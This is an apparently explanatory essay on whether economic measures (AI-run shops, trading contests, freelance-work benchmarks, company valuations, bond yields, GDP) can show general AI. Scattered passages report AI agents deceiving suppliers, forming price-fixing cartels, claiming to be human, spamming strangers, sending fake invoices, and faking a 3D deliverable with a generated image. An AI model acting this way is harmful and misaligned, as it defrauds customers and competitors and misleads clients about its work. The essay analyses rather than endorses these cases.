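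Opus 5 multiplied its money by 22, more than twice the gain that Suleyman asked for, but multiplying $500 in a simulation with plenty of customers is much easier than multiplying $100,000 in a real market. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the same simulated year, nearly six times as much as Opus 5 made. It did not get that figure by having people play the simulation.

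The simulation removes the attribution problem because nobody helps the agent, and every model faces the same market. The test is still narrow. Running the machine takes planning, negotiation and bookkeeping over thousands of messages, which is much broader than choosing ads, but it is one small business with rules that the designers wrote.

In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete in the same place. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with $3,200. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the contest, but TechFeed's more detailed account assigns that figure to the solo test.) One round is not enough to show that Sol is the better competitor. But Opus 5 made 37% less than it did alone, a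 rare measurement of how much rivals can reduce a model's earnings when its ability stays constant.

The contest also shows why legality matters. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, the models were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Price-fixing agreements between competitors are a crime in the United States, but money made through them still counts toward the score.

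Bad behavior does not always go with higher earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception that earlier Claude models had used, and Opus 4.8 earned less than they had. Its lower balance may partly reflect better conduct, in which case the score understates its ability. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, the next model, lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Fable 5 still did poorly, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*.

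### Real shops

In Project Vend, which began in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that the agent, called Claudius, lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. Anthropic reported that Claudius's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800 in a month. The agent also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15.

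Claudius did better in a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the newer model was introduced along with revised instructions, extra tools and additional agents in new roles, so nobody can tell which change helped most. To isolate the model's effect, Anthropic would also have had to run the old model with the new tools. The customers were unusual too, because most of them worked for Anthropic.

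A similar kiosk in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal started with $1,000 and failed completely. Journalists talked the agent into giving away its stock, and Futurism reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 led the simulated test. The newer model may well have been better, but the simulation also had no reporters trying to make the business fail.

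Andon Labs then tried a much larger shop. In spring 2026 it gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 (the same starting sum as in Suleyman's test), a credit card and a store in San Francisco with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock, interviewed applicants, and hired painters by phone. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the shop had lost about $13,000 by April and that Luna calculated the shop needed about $500 a day to break even.

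Half of that $500 goes to rent. The startup Andon Labs signed the lease and obtained the permits, and it legally employs the staff and handles personnel matters, so the results depend partly on its decisions.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely. In September, Slashdot reported in the headline of *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The post links to a report by the news site SFGate.

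Luna's handling of staff is more informative than the loss, because many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months, especially at that rent. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written. A human manager would be unlikely to forget such a policy so completely. A second shop with a human manager, the same budget and a similar lease would show how much of the loss was Luna's fault.

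Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent named Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presents it as a success, and Distill Intelligence gives its sales as 44,000 kronor, roughly $5,000, before deducting rent, wages and ingredients. The café may have done well because of its location or curiosity about it. Luna's shop, which had the same owner, soon ran out of customers.

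Real shops run by AI systems start with a fixed amount of money and test a wider range of abilities than simulations do. But it is still hard to tell how much of a shop's performance is due to the AI, because the owners keep intervening and market conditions affect it too. Luck also affects performance, since there is only one shop of each kind.

### Trading contests

Trading contests use real money and give quick results. The startup Nof1 held the first season of its Alpha Arena contest in autumn 2025. Six models each received $10,000 and the same instructions, and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Protos reported the results in *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

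| Model | Gain or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

The AI systems in Nof1's contest finished with a combined loss of 28%. But on October 27, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. If Nof1 had stopped the contest that day, the headlines might have been about two AI systems that could double an investment in days.

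The models did no better in a later round. According to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* (May 2026), eight models traded American technology stocks in four two-week contests. They lost about a third of their capital, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. The best result came from Grok 4.20, which made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. Frequent trading had already proved costly in the first season, when fees wiped out many small gains.

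The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests, and Business Standard reports that at least one model made money in each. The median model was profitable in only two. Chance alone could produce this pattern. If each entry has a 6-in-32 chance of a profit, the rate in Alpha Arena, and the results are independent, a contest with eight entries has an 81% chance of at least one profitable model.

These losses are weak evidence for or against general intelligence. Most professional fund managers fail to beat the market, and Medallion made its fortune with narrow methods. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, also says language models need sophisticated software and data around them to have even a chance of making money, so a profitable entry might succeed because of the person who built that software. Every model in a contest trades in the same market, but two weeks of rising prices would still favor one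 that tends to buy rather than bet on falling prices, as Claude did.

### SWE-Lancer's price tags

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in February 2025, consists of 1,488 software jobs from Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. The original client had paid $1 million in total for them, from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. If a model's code passes the tests that engineers wrote for a job, the model is credited with its price but receives no money. More than half of the $1 million comes from a different kind of task, in which the model only has to pick the best of several proposals from freelancers.

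Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first SWE-Lancer results, with about $400,000 of the $1 million. It completed 26% of the coding jobs in the main public set. Later models improved quickly, and OpenAI reported 81% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI did not include SWE-Lancer in the tables it published with GPT-6 Astra that September, perhaps because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models.

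SWE-Lancer removes most of the attribution problem, because the model writes the code without a sales team or a famous brand. It also removes market conditions by fixing prices. But it is very narrow, because all the jobs come from one company, Expensify, which makes expense software.

The fixed prices also make the dollar total a poor forecast of income. Expensify paid those amounts when only people could do the work, and competition between AI companies would push prices far lower. A model could therefore score close to $1 million on the test when the same jobs would earn only a small fraction of that.

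### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), which Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety developed, covers a much wider range of work. It uses 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and product design. The projects were worth $143,991 in total, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained reviewers compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

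The first results, in October 2025, were very low, but scores have risen quickly since. The third column converts each percentage into projects.

| Model | Projects completed acceptably | Out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the first leader | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

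The last two scores are from October 2026, when Scale Labs listed Opus 5.5 first and Astra second. They differ by one project, so they are effectively tied.

Part of the increase from 2.5% to 21% came from the testers' software and budgets rather than from better models. The first systems could spend up to $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the 2026 tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave systems up to 24 hours of working time and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also criticized each result so that the first could revise it. These changes make the test a better measure of what a model can do.

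RLI covers a wider range of work than the other tests that use real projects, but it excludes physical work, jobs whose results take a long time to judge, and anything that requires talking to a client. The last exclusion is important because finding out what the client wants is often the hardest part of freelance work.

A system with a high score may not be profitable. Suppose Fable 5 offered to do all 240 projects and clients paid only for acceptable work. If the 38 it completed were worth the median price of $200, it would earn $7,600, or about $32 for each project it attempted. If each attempt cost $50, it would spend $12,000 and lose $4,400. The clients of the other 202 projects would also leave bad reviews. A person who knew which jobs suited the model could make money with it, but would deserve some of the credit for the profit.

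Earnings could also be higher than the score suggests if clients fail to notice bad work. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to deliver a bathroom redesign as a 3D model with realistic pictures. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. The reviewers caught this by opening the 3D file, but a client in a hurry might have paid. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which was much too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.3%.

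### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, comes closest to Nilsson's employment test because it starts from a list of occupations. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and real estate agents, from the industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and others in the same occupation compared the AI's result with a human's without knowing which was which. Each task has a price based on how long it takes and what the occupation pays.

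Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 48% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 had reached 83% by March 2026. Newer models have probably passed that, but they have little room left to improve on this measure.

Like SWE-Lancer, GDPval removes attribution and market conditions, and it is the broadest of these tests. But each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and usually ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, so a score of 83% does not mean that a model could replace 83% of workers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can automate whole professions.

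An AI system's score on tests based on paid work depends heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, matched or beat professionals in 71% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of RLI projects. GDPval consists mostly of office work, which GPT-5.2 did well, whereas RLI requires finished 3D models, videos and other complicated files, which the model was bad at making. The two tests would have led to opposite conclusions about whether GPT-5.2 could do "most economically valuable work", the standard in the OpenAI charter.

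### From good work to paying customers

An AI system can do excellent work and still earn nothing if nobody buys it. AI Daily Digest (2026) summarizes a September 2026 test in which Bottleneck Labs gave seven frontier models $300 each and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None of them earned any revenue. The test cost about $3,200, of which $2,800 went on running the models and about $400 on their businesses.

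Some models failed in ways that had nothing to do with the market. Muse did nothing for more than 40 of the 72 hours. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers fake invoices for $12,431. If one recipient had paid, Qwen would have won through fraud, and a test that counted only money would have ranked it the most capable model.

The lack of earnings is weaker evidence because three days is very little time to build a business, and a person who could work only online, with $300 and no contacts, might also earn nothing.

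AI agents also have few customers of their own. *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a funding proposal on Manifund, describes an agent whose only income came from rewards people offered for specific tasks. In August 2026 its developer counted 15,155 listings on x402, a payment network through which agents can sell services to each other. Total sales over 30 days were about $32,000, and 68% went to a single seller of gift cards. The other listings averaged about 70 cents each, and the median was two cents. Another marketplace had 290 AI sellers and had never recorded a contract.

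Hardly anyone tried the agents' work, so these figures cannot show that it was bad. New human freelancers also struggle to find their first clients, although they can ask friends for work. A fairer test would give 50 people and 50 runs of a model the same budget, new accounts and six months, ban both groups from using personal contacts, and disqualify anyone who broke the law. The testers would subtract the cost of running the model and compare median results, so that one lucky run could not decide the outcome. If the model matched the people in ten very different kinds of business, its earnings would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than a single agent with $1 million.

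## What a company's market value says about AGI

A company's market value measures what investors expect it to earn later, while the shops and freelance tests measure what AI systems can earn now. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, although it had made an operating loss in the previous quarter.

In the standard formula, a company's value today is the sum of the money its shareholders can expect in each future year, reduced for the wait and the risk:

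value today = E₁ / (1 + r) + E₂ / (1 + r)² + E₃ / (1 + r)³ + …

E₁ is the money expected in the first year, E₂ in the second, and so on. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and taking the risk. A payment of $1 trillion in 20 years is worth $215 billion today at a discount rate of 8%, but only $149 billion at 10%. The value falls by 31% even though the company and its products haven't changed. An AI model's current abilities affect the formula only by changing what investors expect of later years.

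A value of $1.75 trillion also doesn't require AGI. At a discount rate of 10%, a company is worth that much if investors expect it to earn $175 billion a year indefinitely. Alphabet, which makes most of its money from ads, was worth more than $2 trillion at the end of 2024.

### The probability of AGI that a price implies

Suppose investors think a company will be worth A if it builds AGI and N if it doesn't, and that the chance of AGI is p. Today's value, V, is then the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

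V = pA + (1 − p)N

Solving for p gives:

p = (V − N) / (A − N)

The table uses Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion and assumes that AGI would make it worth $10 trillion.

| Value without AGI (N) | Implied probability of AGI (p) |
|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 13% |
| $1 trillion | 8% |
| $1.5 trillion | 3% |

The result depends heavily on N, which nobody can observe. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that PitchBook analysts valued Anthropic at $1.42 trillion before the listing. If that estimate left AGI out, N is $1.42 trillion and p is about 4%. If the estimate already allowed for some chance of AGI, p is higher because N is lower.

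Even V depends on which shares are counted. The $1.75 trillion figure is "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those owed to employees. The National's figure, which includes only existing shares, is $1.27 trillion. Putting that figure into the formula with N at $1 trillion would give 3% instead of 8%, so all three values have to be based on the same way of counting shares.

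A also has to be discounted to its present value. If AGI would make Anthropic worth $10 trillion in ten years, A is only $3.9 trillion at a 10% discount rate. With N at $1 trillion, using $3.9 trillion for A instead of $10 trillion raises p from 8% to 26%. A low share price can therefore mean that investors expect AGI to arrive late rather than never.

### What AGI would leave for shareholders

The $10 trillion is the most doubtful number in the calculation, because a company could build AGI without profiting much from it. Rivals with equally good models could push prices down to the cost of computing. Anthropic has warned investors that cheaper open-weight models could put pressure on its prices. A government could tax most of the profits or take over the company, and a catastrophe could kill the shareholders.

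A is therefore an average over several outcomes. The chances and values below are invented for illustration.

| If Anthropic builds AGI | Chance | Value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps a large lead | 30% | $20 trillion |
| Rivals soon match it | 40% | $2 trillion |
| A government takes most of the profit | 20% | $0.5 trillion |
| Catastrophe | 10% | Nothing |

These figures give an A of $6.9 trillion and, with N at $1 trillion, a p of 13%. If the chance of a large lead falls to 10% and the chance that rivals catch up rises to 60%, A drops to $3.3 trillion and p rises to 33%. The same share price can therefore reflect a much stronger belief in AGI if investors expect the company to gain less from it.

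AGI could even lower Anthropic's market value. If the company were worth $2 trillion without AGI and $1.5 trillion with it, a price of $1.75 trillion would imply a 50% chance of AGI, and a falling price would mean that investors thought AGI more likely. The formula also assumes that only Anthropic might build AGI. If OpenAI built it first, Anthropic's shares might collapse, and that possibility lowers N.

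Investors may also value a dollar differently in a world with AGI. If AGI made nearly everyone rich, an extra dollar would matter less, so investors would pay less for shares that do well only in that world, and p would be too low. If AGI put people out of work, AI shares would act as insurance, so investors might pay more than the expected profits justify, and p would be too high.

### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

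Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, and they began trading on November 19, 2026. The table multiplies the share price by the number of shares behind the $1.75 trillion figure to get a fully diluted value, then converts that value into a probability, with N at $1 trillion and A at $10 trillion.

| | Share price | Company value | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 5% |
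| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | 11% |
| First close, November 19 | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | 8% |
| Low, November 25 | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| Close, December 3 | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion | 13% |

The low is from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the last price is from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026). The price fell by a third in six days, then rose by 64% in eight days. Claude's abilities cannot have fallen and risen in the same way. The swings don't have to reflect changing beliefs about AGI either. If investors had held p at 8% throughout, the same prices would imply that N rose from about $0.6 trillion at the low to $1.5 trillion on December 3.

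Most of the reported causes of the fall in Anthropic's share price had little to do with Claude's abilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* describes a general fall in technology shares and fears that higher interest rates would make data centers more expensive. Jensen Huang had also left his job as Nvidia's chief executive, and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* calls much of the loss "sentiment driven" and adds that Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, had each sold more than $280 million in shares the day after the debut.

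The supply of shares also affected Anthropic's market value. Early holders of up to 315 million shares could sell them from the first day, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*. During the recovery, investors expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq-100 index, which would require funds that track the index to buy its shares, whatever their managers thought of its models.

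News about capability may have played some part in the December rise. finanzen.at credits the rise partly to Anthropic's research on cryptography, along with favorable analyst ratings and the company's addition to another index. But the model had these abilities before Anthropic published the results. The price moved when investors learned of them, as it should if market value measures what investors believe.

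Expectations had been just as unstable before the listing. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and some considered $1.1 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on November 5. On the table's assumptions, p fell from 11% to 1% in about a month.

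Over longer periods, Anthropic's value followed its sales more closely. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts its value in 2024 at around $20 billion. Its run rate was then approaching $1 billion, so investors were paying a little over 20 times its annualized sales. In November 2026, its value of $1.75 trillion was about 22 times its October run rate of $81 billion. The value had risen almost ninetyfold, but investors were paying about the same for each dollar of sales, so the rise alone doesn't show that they thought AGI had become more likely.

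### A chatbot's billion-dollar coin

Prices can also have almost no connection to profits. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and AI researcher, created Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted jokes and prophecies on the social network X. That October an anonymous person launched Goatseus Maximus, a memecoin, which is a cryptocurrency based on a joke. Truth Terminal promoted it, and by mid-November its total market value was more than $1 billion. The coin later lost more than 90% of that value.

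A memecoin pays its owners nothing, so every E in the valuation formula is zero, and buyers can gain only by selling to someone who will pay more. The $1 billion value reflected what traders expected other traders to pay. Ayrey had built the chatbot on one of Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download, and thousands of equally capable chatbots had no coin. The chatbot might still have passed a loose version of Fridman's billion-dollar test.

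### Why prices might contain information

The argument for taking share prices seriously is that they combine knowledge scattered among many people. An engineer may know that a new model is disappointing, a customer may know that its staff have stopped using it, and a chip supplier may know that orders have slowed. Each can profit by trading on what they know, and their trades move the price. People who guess badly lose money and, with it, influence over the price.

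Share prices can reflect information before it is publicly confirmed. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, investors sold shares in all four of its main contractors. By the end of the day, Morton Thiokol had fallen by about 12% and the others by about 3%. Months later, a presidential commission traced the explosion to a seal in Thiokol's rocket boosters.

The Challenger case had a definite answer, and one company stood to lose money because of it. AGI has no agreed definition, may be years away, and might either enrich or ruin a given company. Prices can combine scattered knowledge about Anthropic's orders more easily than knowledge about AGI, which perhaps nobody has.

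The economist Basil Halperin thinks investors look far ahead. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he discusses an essay by the research firm Citrini that went viral in February 2026. It imagined a memo from June 2028 describing how AI had destroyed office jobs and consumer spending. Share prices fell, and Halperin took this as a sign of how forward-looking markets are. If the essay did cause the fall, it could also be a sign that investors are easily swayed, since an imagined memo is not new evidence about any company.

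### The dispute over a bubble

*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, by the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), argues that AI is in a bubble, meaning that prices are far above what future profits can justify. It estimates that the largest cloud companies need $13 trillion to $18 trillion in revenue over ten years to justify their spending on AI infrastructure. Several independent estimates agree that this requires $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year in additional AI revenue by 2030, five to six times current revenue.

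They also doubt that the AI labs can keep much of the profit. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the infrastructure they use, and some large customers have been switching to open models. In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60, more than twice Uber's rate of loss in 2016 and over five times Amazon's in 1999. If the labs failed, the cloud companies that invested in them would lose both a major customer and part of their investment income.

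Rising valuations can also make other companies look more profitable. Hindustan Times reports that the earnings of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, grew by 50% in the second quarter of 2026. Without the gains that Alphabet and Amazon recorded on their stakes in private companies, earnings grew by 32%. Investors who paid more for Alphabet because of those gains were partly responding to what other investors had paid for AI labs.

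The main reply is that revenue is growing faster than investment. Understanding AI reports that the industry's run rate rose 4.2-fold in the year to October 2026, while five of the largest technology companies increased their capital spending by 118%. To reach Bernstein and Cummings's range in four years, the run rate would need to grow from $345 billion by roughly 60% to 75% a year, which is far slower than its current growth. Exponential View calculates that Anthropic could cover its costs if its revenue grew by about 2% a month (27% a year) through 2030.

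The same figures can support both sides. AI revenue rose from about 19% of the five companies' annualized capital spending to about 37% in a year, which favors the optimists. But the gap between revenue and spending widened from roughly $340 billion to $575 billion, and someone has to finance it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on equipment than their operations bring in. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round and got $11 billion.

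The optimists have the better case on demand, since the growth they need is modest by recent standards. Their case on profit is weaker, because rapid sales growth doesn't show which companies will profit. Goldman Sachs researchers consider $1 trillion in yearly revenue enough for a reasonable return on the data centers of 2026 and 2027, but that return also depends on AI developers earning a 30% margin.

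A crash in AI shares would be weak evidence about AGI, and so would continued high prices. Bernstein and Cummings expect AI to produce trillions of dollars in profit eventually, but too late to justify the present spending. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% after the internet bubble burst in 2000, yet online shopping later transformed retail. AI shares could likewise crash because of high debts or fierce competition while models kept improving. Ordinary growth in AI sales could also keep prices high.

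Another reason for caution is that promises about AGI can attract investment for much longer than most technology hype, as *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues. Most hype ends when a product disappoints, but promises about AGI concern a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them. The study interprets statements by AI leaders and doesn't estimate how much of any company's value comes from such promises. Anthropic's shareholders can also check quarterly accounts, and they were willing to sell within days.

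High share prices can help bring about AGI. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion in a share sale and another $26 billion by selling shares privately, to help pay for about $900 billion in computing commitments. If more computing produces better models, investors' belief in AGI makes AGI more likely, whether or not that belief was justified when they bought.

### Interest rates as a test of expectations

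*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that interest rates are a better signal than share prices. It defines "transformative AI" as AI that either makes world output grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. Extinction would make shares worthless, so hope of growth and fear of extinction could offset each other and leave share prices unchanged. But both prospects give people less reason to save, because they expect either to be rich later anyway or not to be alive to use their savings. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest.

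Their argument uses the Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics:

r = δ + θg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the expected growth rate. δ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, partly because they might die first, and θ measures how strongly they want to keep their spending even over time. In a forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set δ to 1% and θ to 1. Growth of 2% then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

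The rule also shows why faster growth might not raise share prices, since investors would discount the higher future profits more heavily. If profits grow at the same rate as the economy, the stock market is worth 1 / (r − g) times next year's profits. With δ at 1% and θ at 2, that multiple is 33 when growth is 2% and 17 when growth is 5%.

Actual real rates were far below 31%. The 30-year US rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. The post concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly wrong, in which case traders were passing up more than $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. By March 2026 the rate had risen to 2.75%, which Halperin called the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal range.

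The test is good at ruling out near-certainty and poor at detecting moderate probabilities. The table uses the post's values and assumes annual growth is either 2% or 30% for a bond's whole life.

| Chance of 30% growth | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 31% | 31% |

A 10% chance raises the interest rate by much less than a tenth of the full effect. Lenders value repayment most in the future where they are still relatively poor, so the bond's price depends mainly on the ordinary future. A change of 0.4 percentage points in a 30-year rate would be easy to miss, since government borrowing and central banks can move the rate by more. Halperin accepts a similar limit. He thinks interest rates rule out strong confidence in 30% growth soon, but that it would be hard to use them to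 tell whether investors expected 5% growth instead of 2% or 3%.

There is some evidence for the rule. Chow and colleagues found that when real rates were higher in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth over the following 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. Because these observations overlap and aren't independent, they also used surveys of growth expectations and the effects of new patents, with similar results. None of these countries has had growth close to 30%.

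Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. The Ramsey rule assumes that richer people get less out of each extra dollar, but if AI created new things worth saving for, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life, people who expected rapid growth might save more.

The gains might also go to a few people, leaving everyone else with good reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy people have the most influence on interest rates, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without broad benefits. Economists' models differ on the size and even the direction of the effect. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca calculated that competition to be wealthy when transformative AI arrives could raise one-year interest rates to between 10% and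 16%. A year later, Maresca published a different model in which AGI could lower interest rates.

### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates changed around major AI model releases. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They measured yields, the annual returns on US government bonds, from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. To see how often chance would produce similar changes, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

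Under the Ramsey rule, bond yields should rise if a new model makes investors expect explosive growth or extinction. Yields instead fell after new models came out, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time over a window of 15 days on each side, and 13% of the time over the full 30 days. The second figure is too high to rule out chance with much confidence.

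Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. This makes coincidence less likely, because an unrelated cause would have to occur mainly around the releases that brought the forecast date closer. Leaving out any one date made little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

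The simplest interpretation is hard to believe. In a basic model with θ set to 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over 30 years. Alternatively, it would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Good news about AI should hardly make investors expect a poorer future, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

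The paper discusses three other explanations. AI may be shifting wealth away from the cautious savers who buy government bonds, leading them to save more because they expect to be poorer. It may be enriching people who save most of their gains. Or faster growth may make the US government more likely to repay its debts. The third seems least likely, because the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

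None of these explains why yields did not rise when a release disappointed forecasters. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were good news in a broader sense, because forecasts of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly around them too. The type of release may also matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones.

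Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much more around the AI model releases than around random dates. Investors may have expected the releases, or good news about AI may have raised some companies' prospects and hurt others, so this doesn't mean investors ignored the models.

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, August 2026) used a similar method to test whether AI explains the recent rise in interest rates. It examined four estimates of the natural rate, the real interest rate expected after temporary shocks have passed. All four rose by about a percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021. But they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points across the three-day windows around 26 AI release dates. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise, and news about monetary policy explained none of it.

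This weakens the idea that rates rose because investors gradually came to expect transformative AI. It is only partly independent support for Andrews and Farboodi, since nearly all of its dates come from their list. Three-day windows could also miss much of the reaction. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields began falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model. Investors can also change their minds about AI on days without a release.

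## Economic growth as the test

Share prices and bond yields depend on what investors expect from AI, but Microsoft's Satya Nadella would rather wait for the economic growth itself. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview, Patel asked him whether Microsoft would need AGI to raise its yearly AI revenue tenfold to $130 billion. Nadella replied that growth in GDP, the value of the final goods and services an economy produces, had to come first. In the same answer, he made his remark about "benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%".

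Nadella's threshold varies. In the same interview he also mentioned 5% growth after inflation in the developed world. At an investment firm's meeting that year, he said AGI would have arrived when the developed world was growing at 10%, according to GeekWire (2025). An economy growing 10% a year after inflation doubles in about seven years, while one growing 5% takes about 14.

Patel thought 10% annual growth would require something like AGI. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion in the first year. Within a few years the extra output would approach total human wages, which Patel put at about $60 trillion, so machines would have to do a large part of the work.

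GDP avoids several problems with company revenue. It counts only what the final customer pays, so a $100 coding app adds $100 rather than the $235 that four companies report in total. If OpenAI takes customers from Anthropic, GDP doesn't change. Statisticians also adjust GDP for prices, so a service that becomes cheaper and more widely used can add to output even as its maker's revenue falls. GDP also includes the output of farms, hospitals and building sites, where a narrow system that places ads extremely well can do little.

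### Growth and productivity in 2026

Growth in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, was fairly strong in 2026 but far below 10%. The GDP figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and, for the first quarter, Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). The productivity figures come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

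| US measure | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| GDP, first quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |
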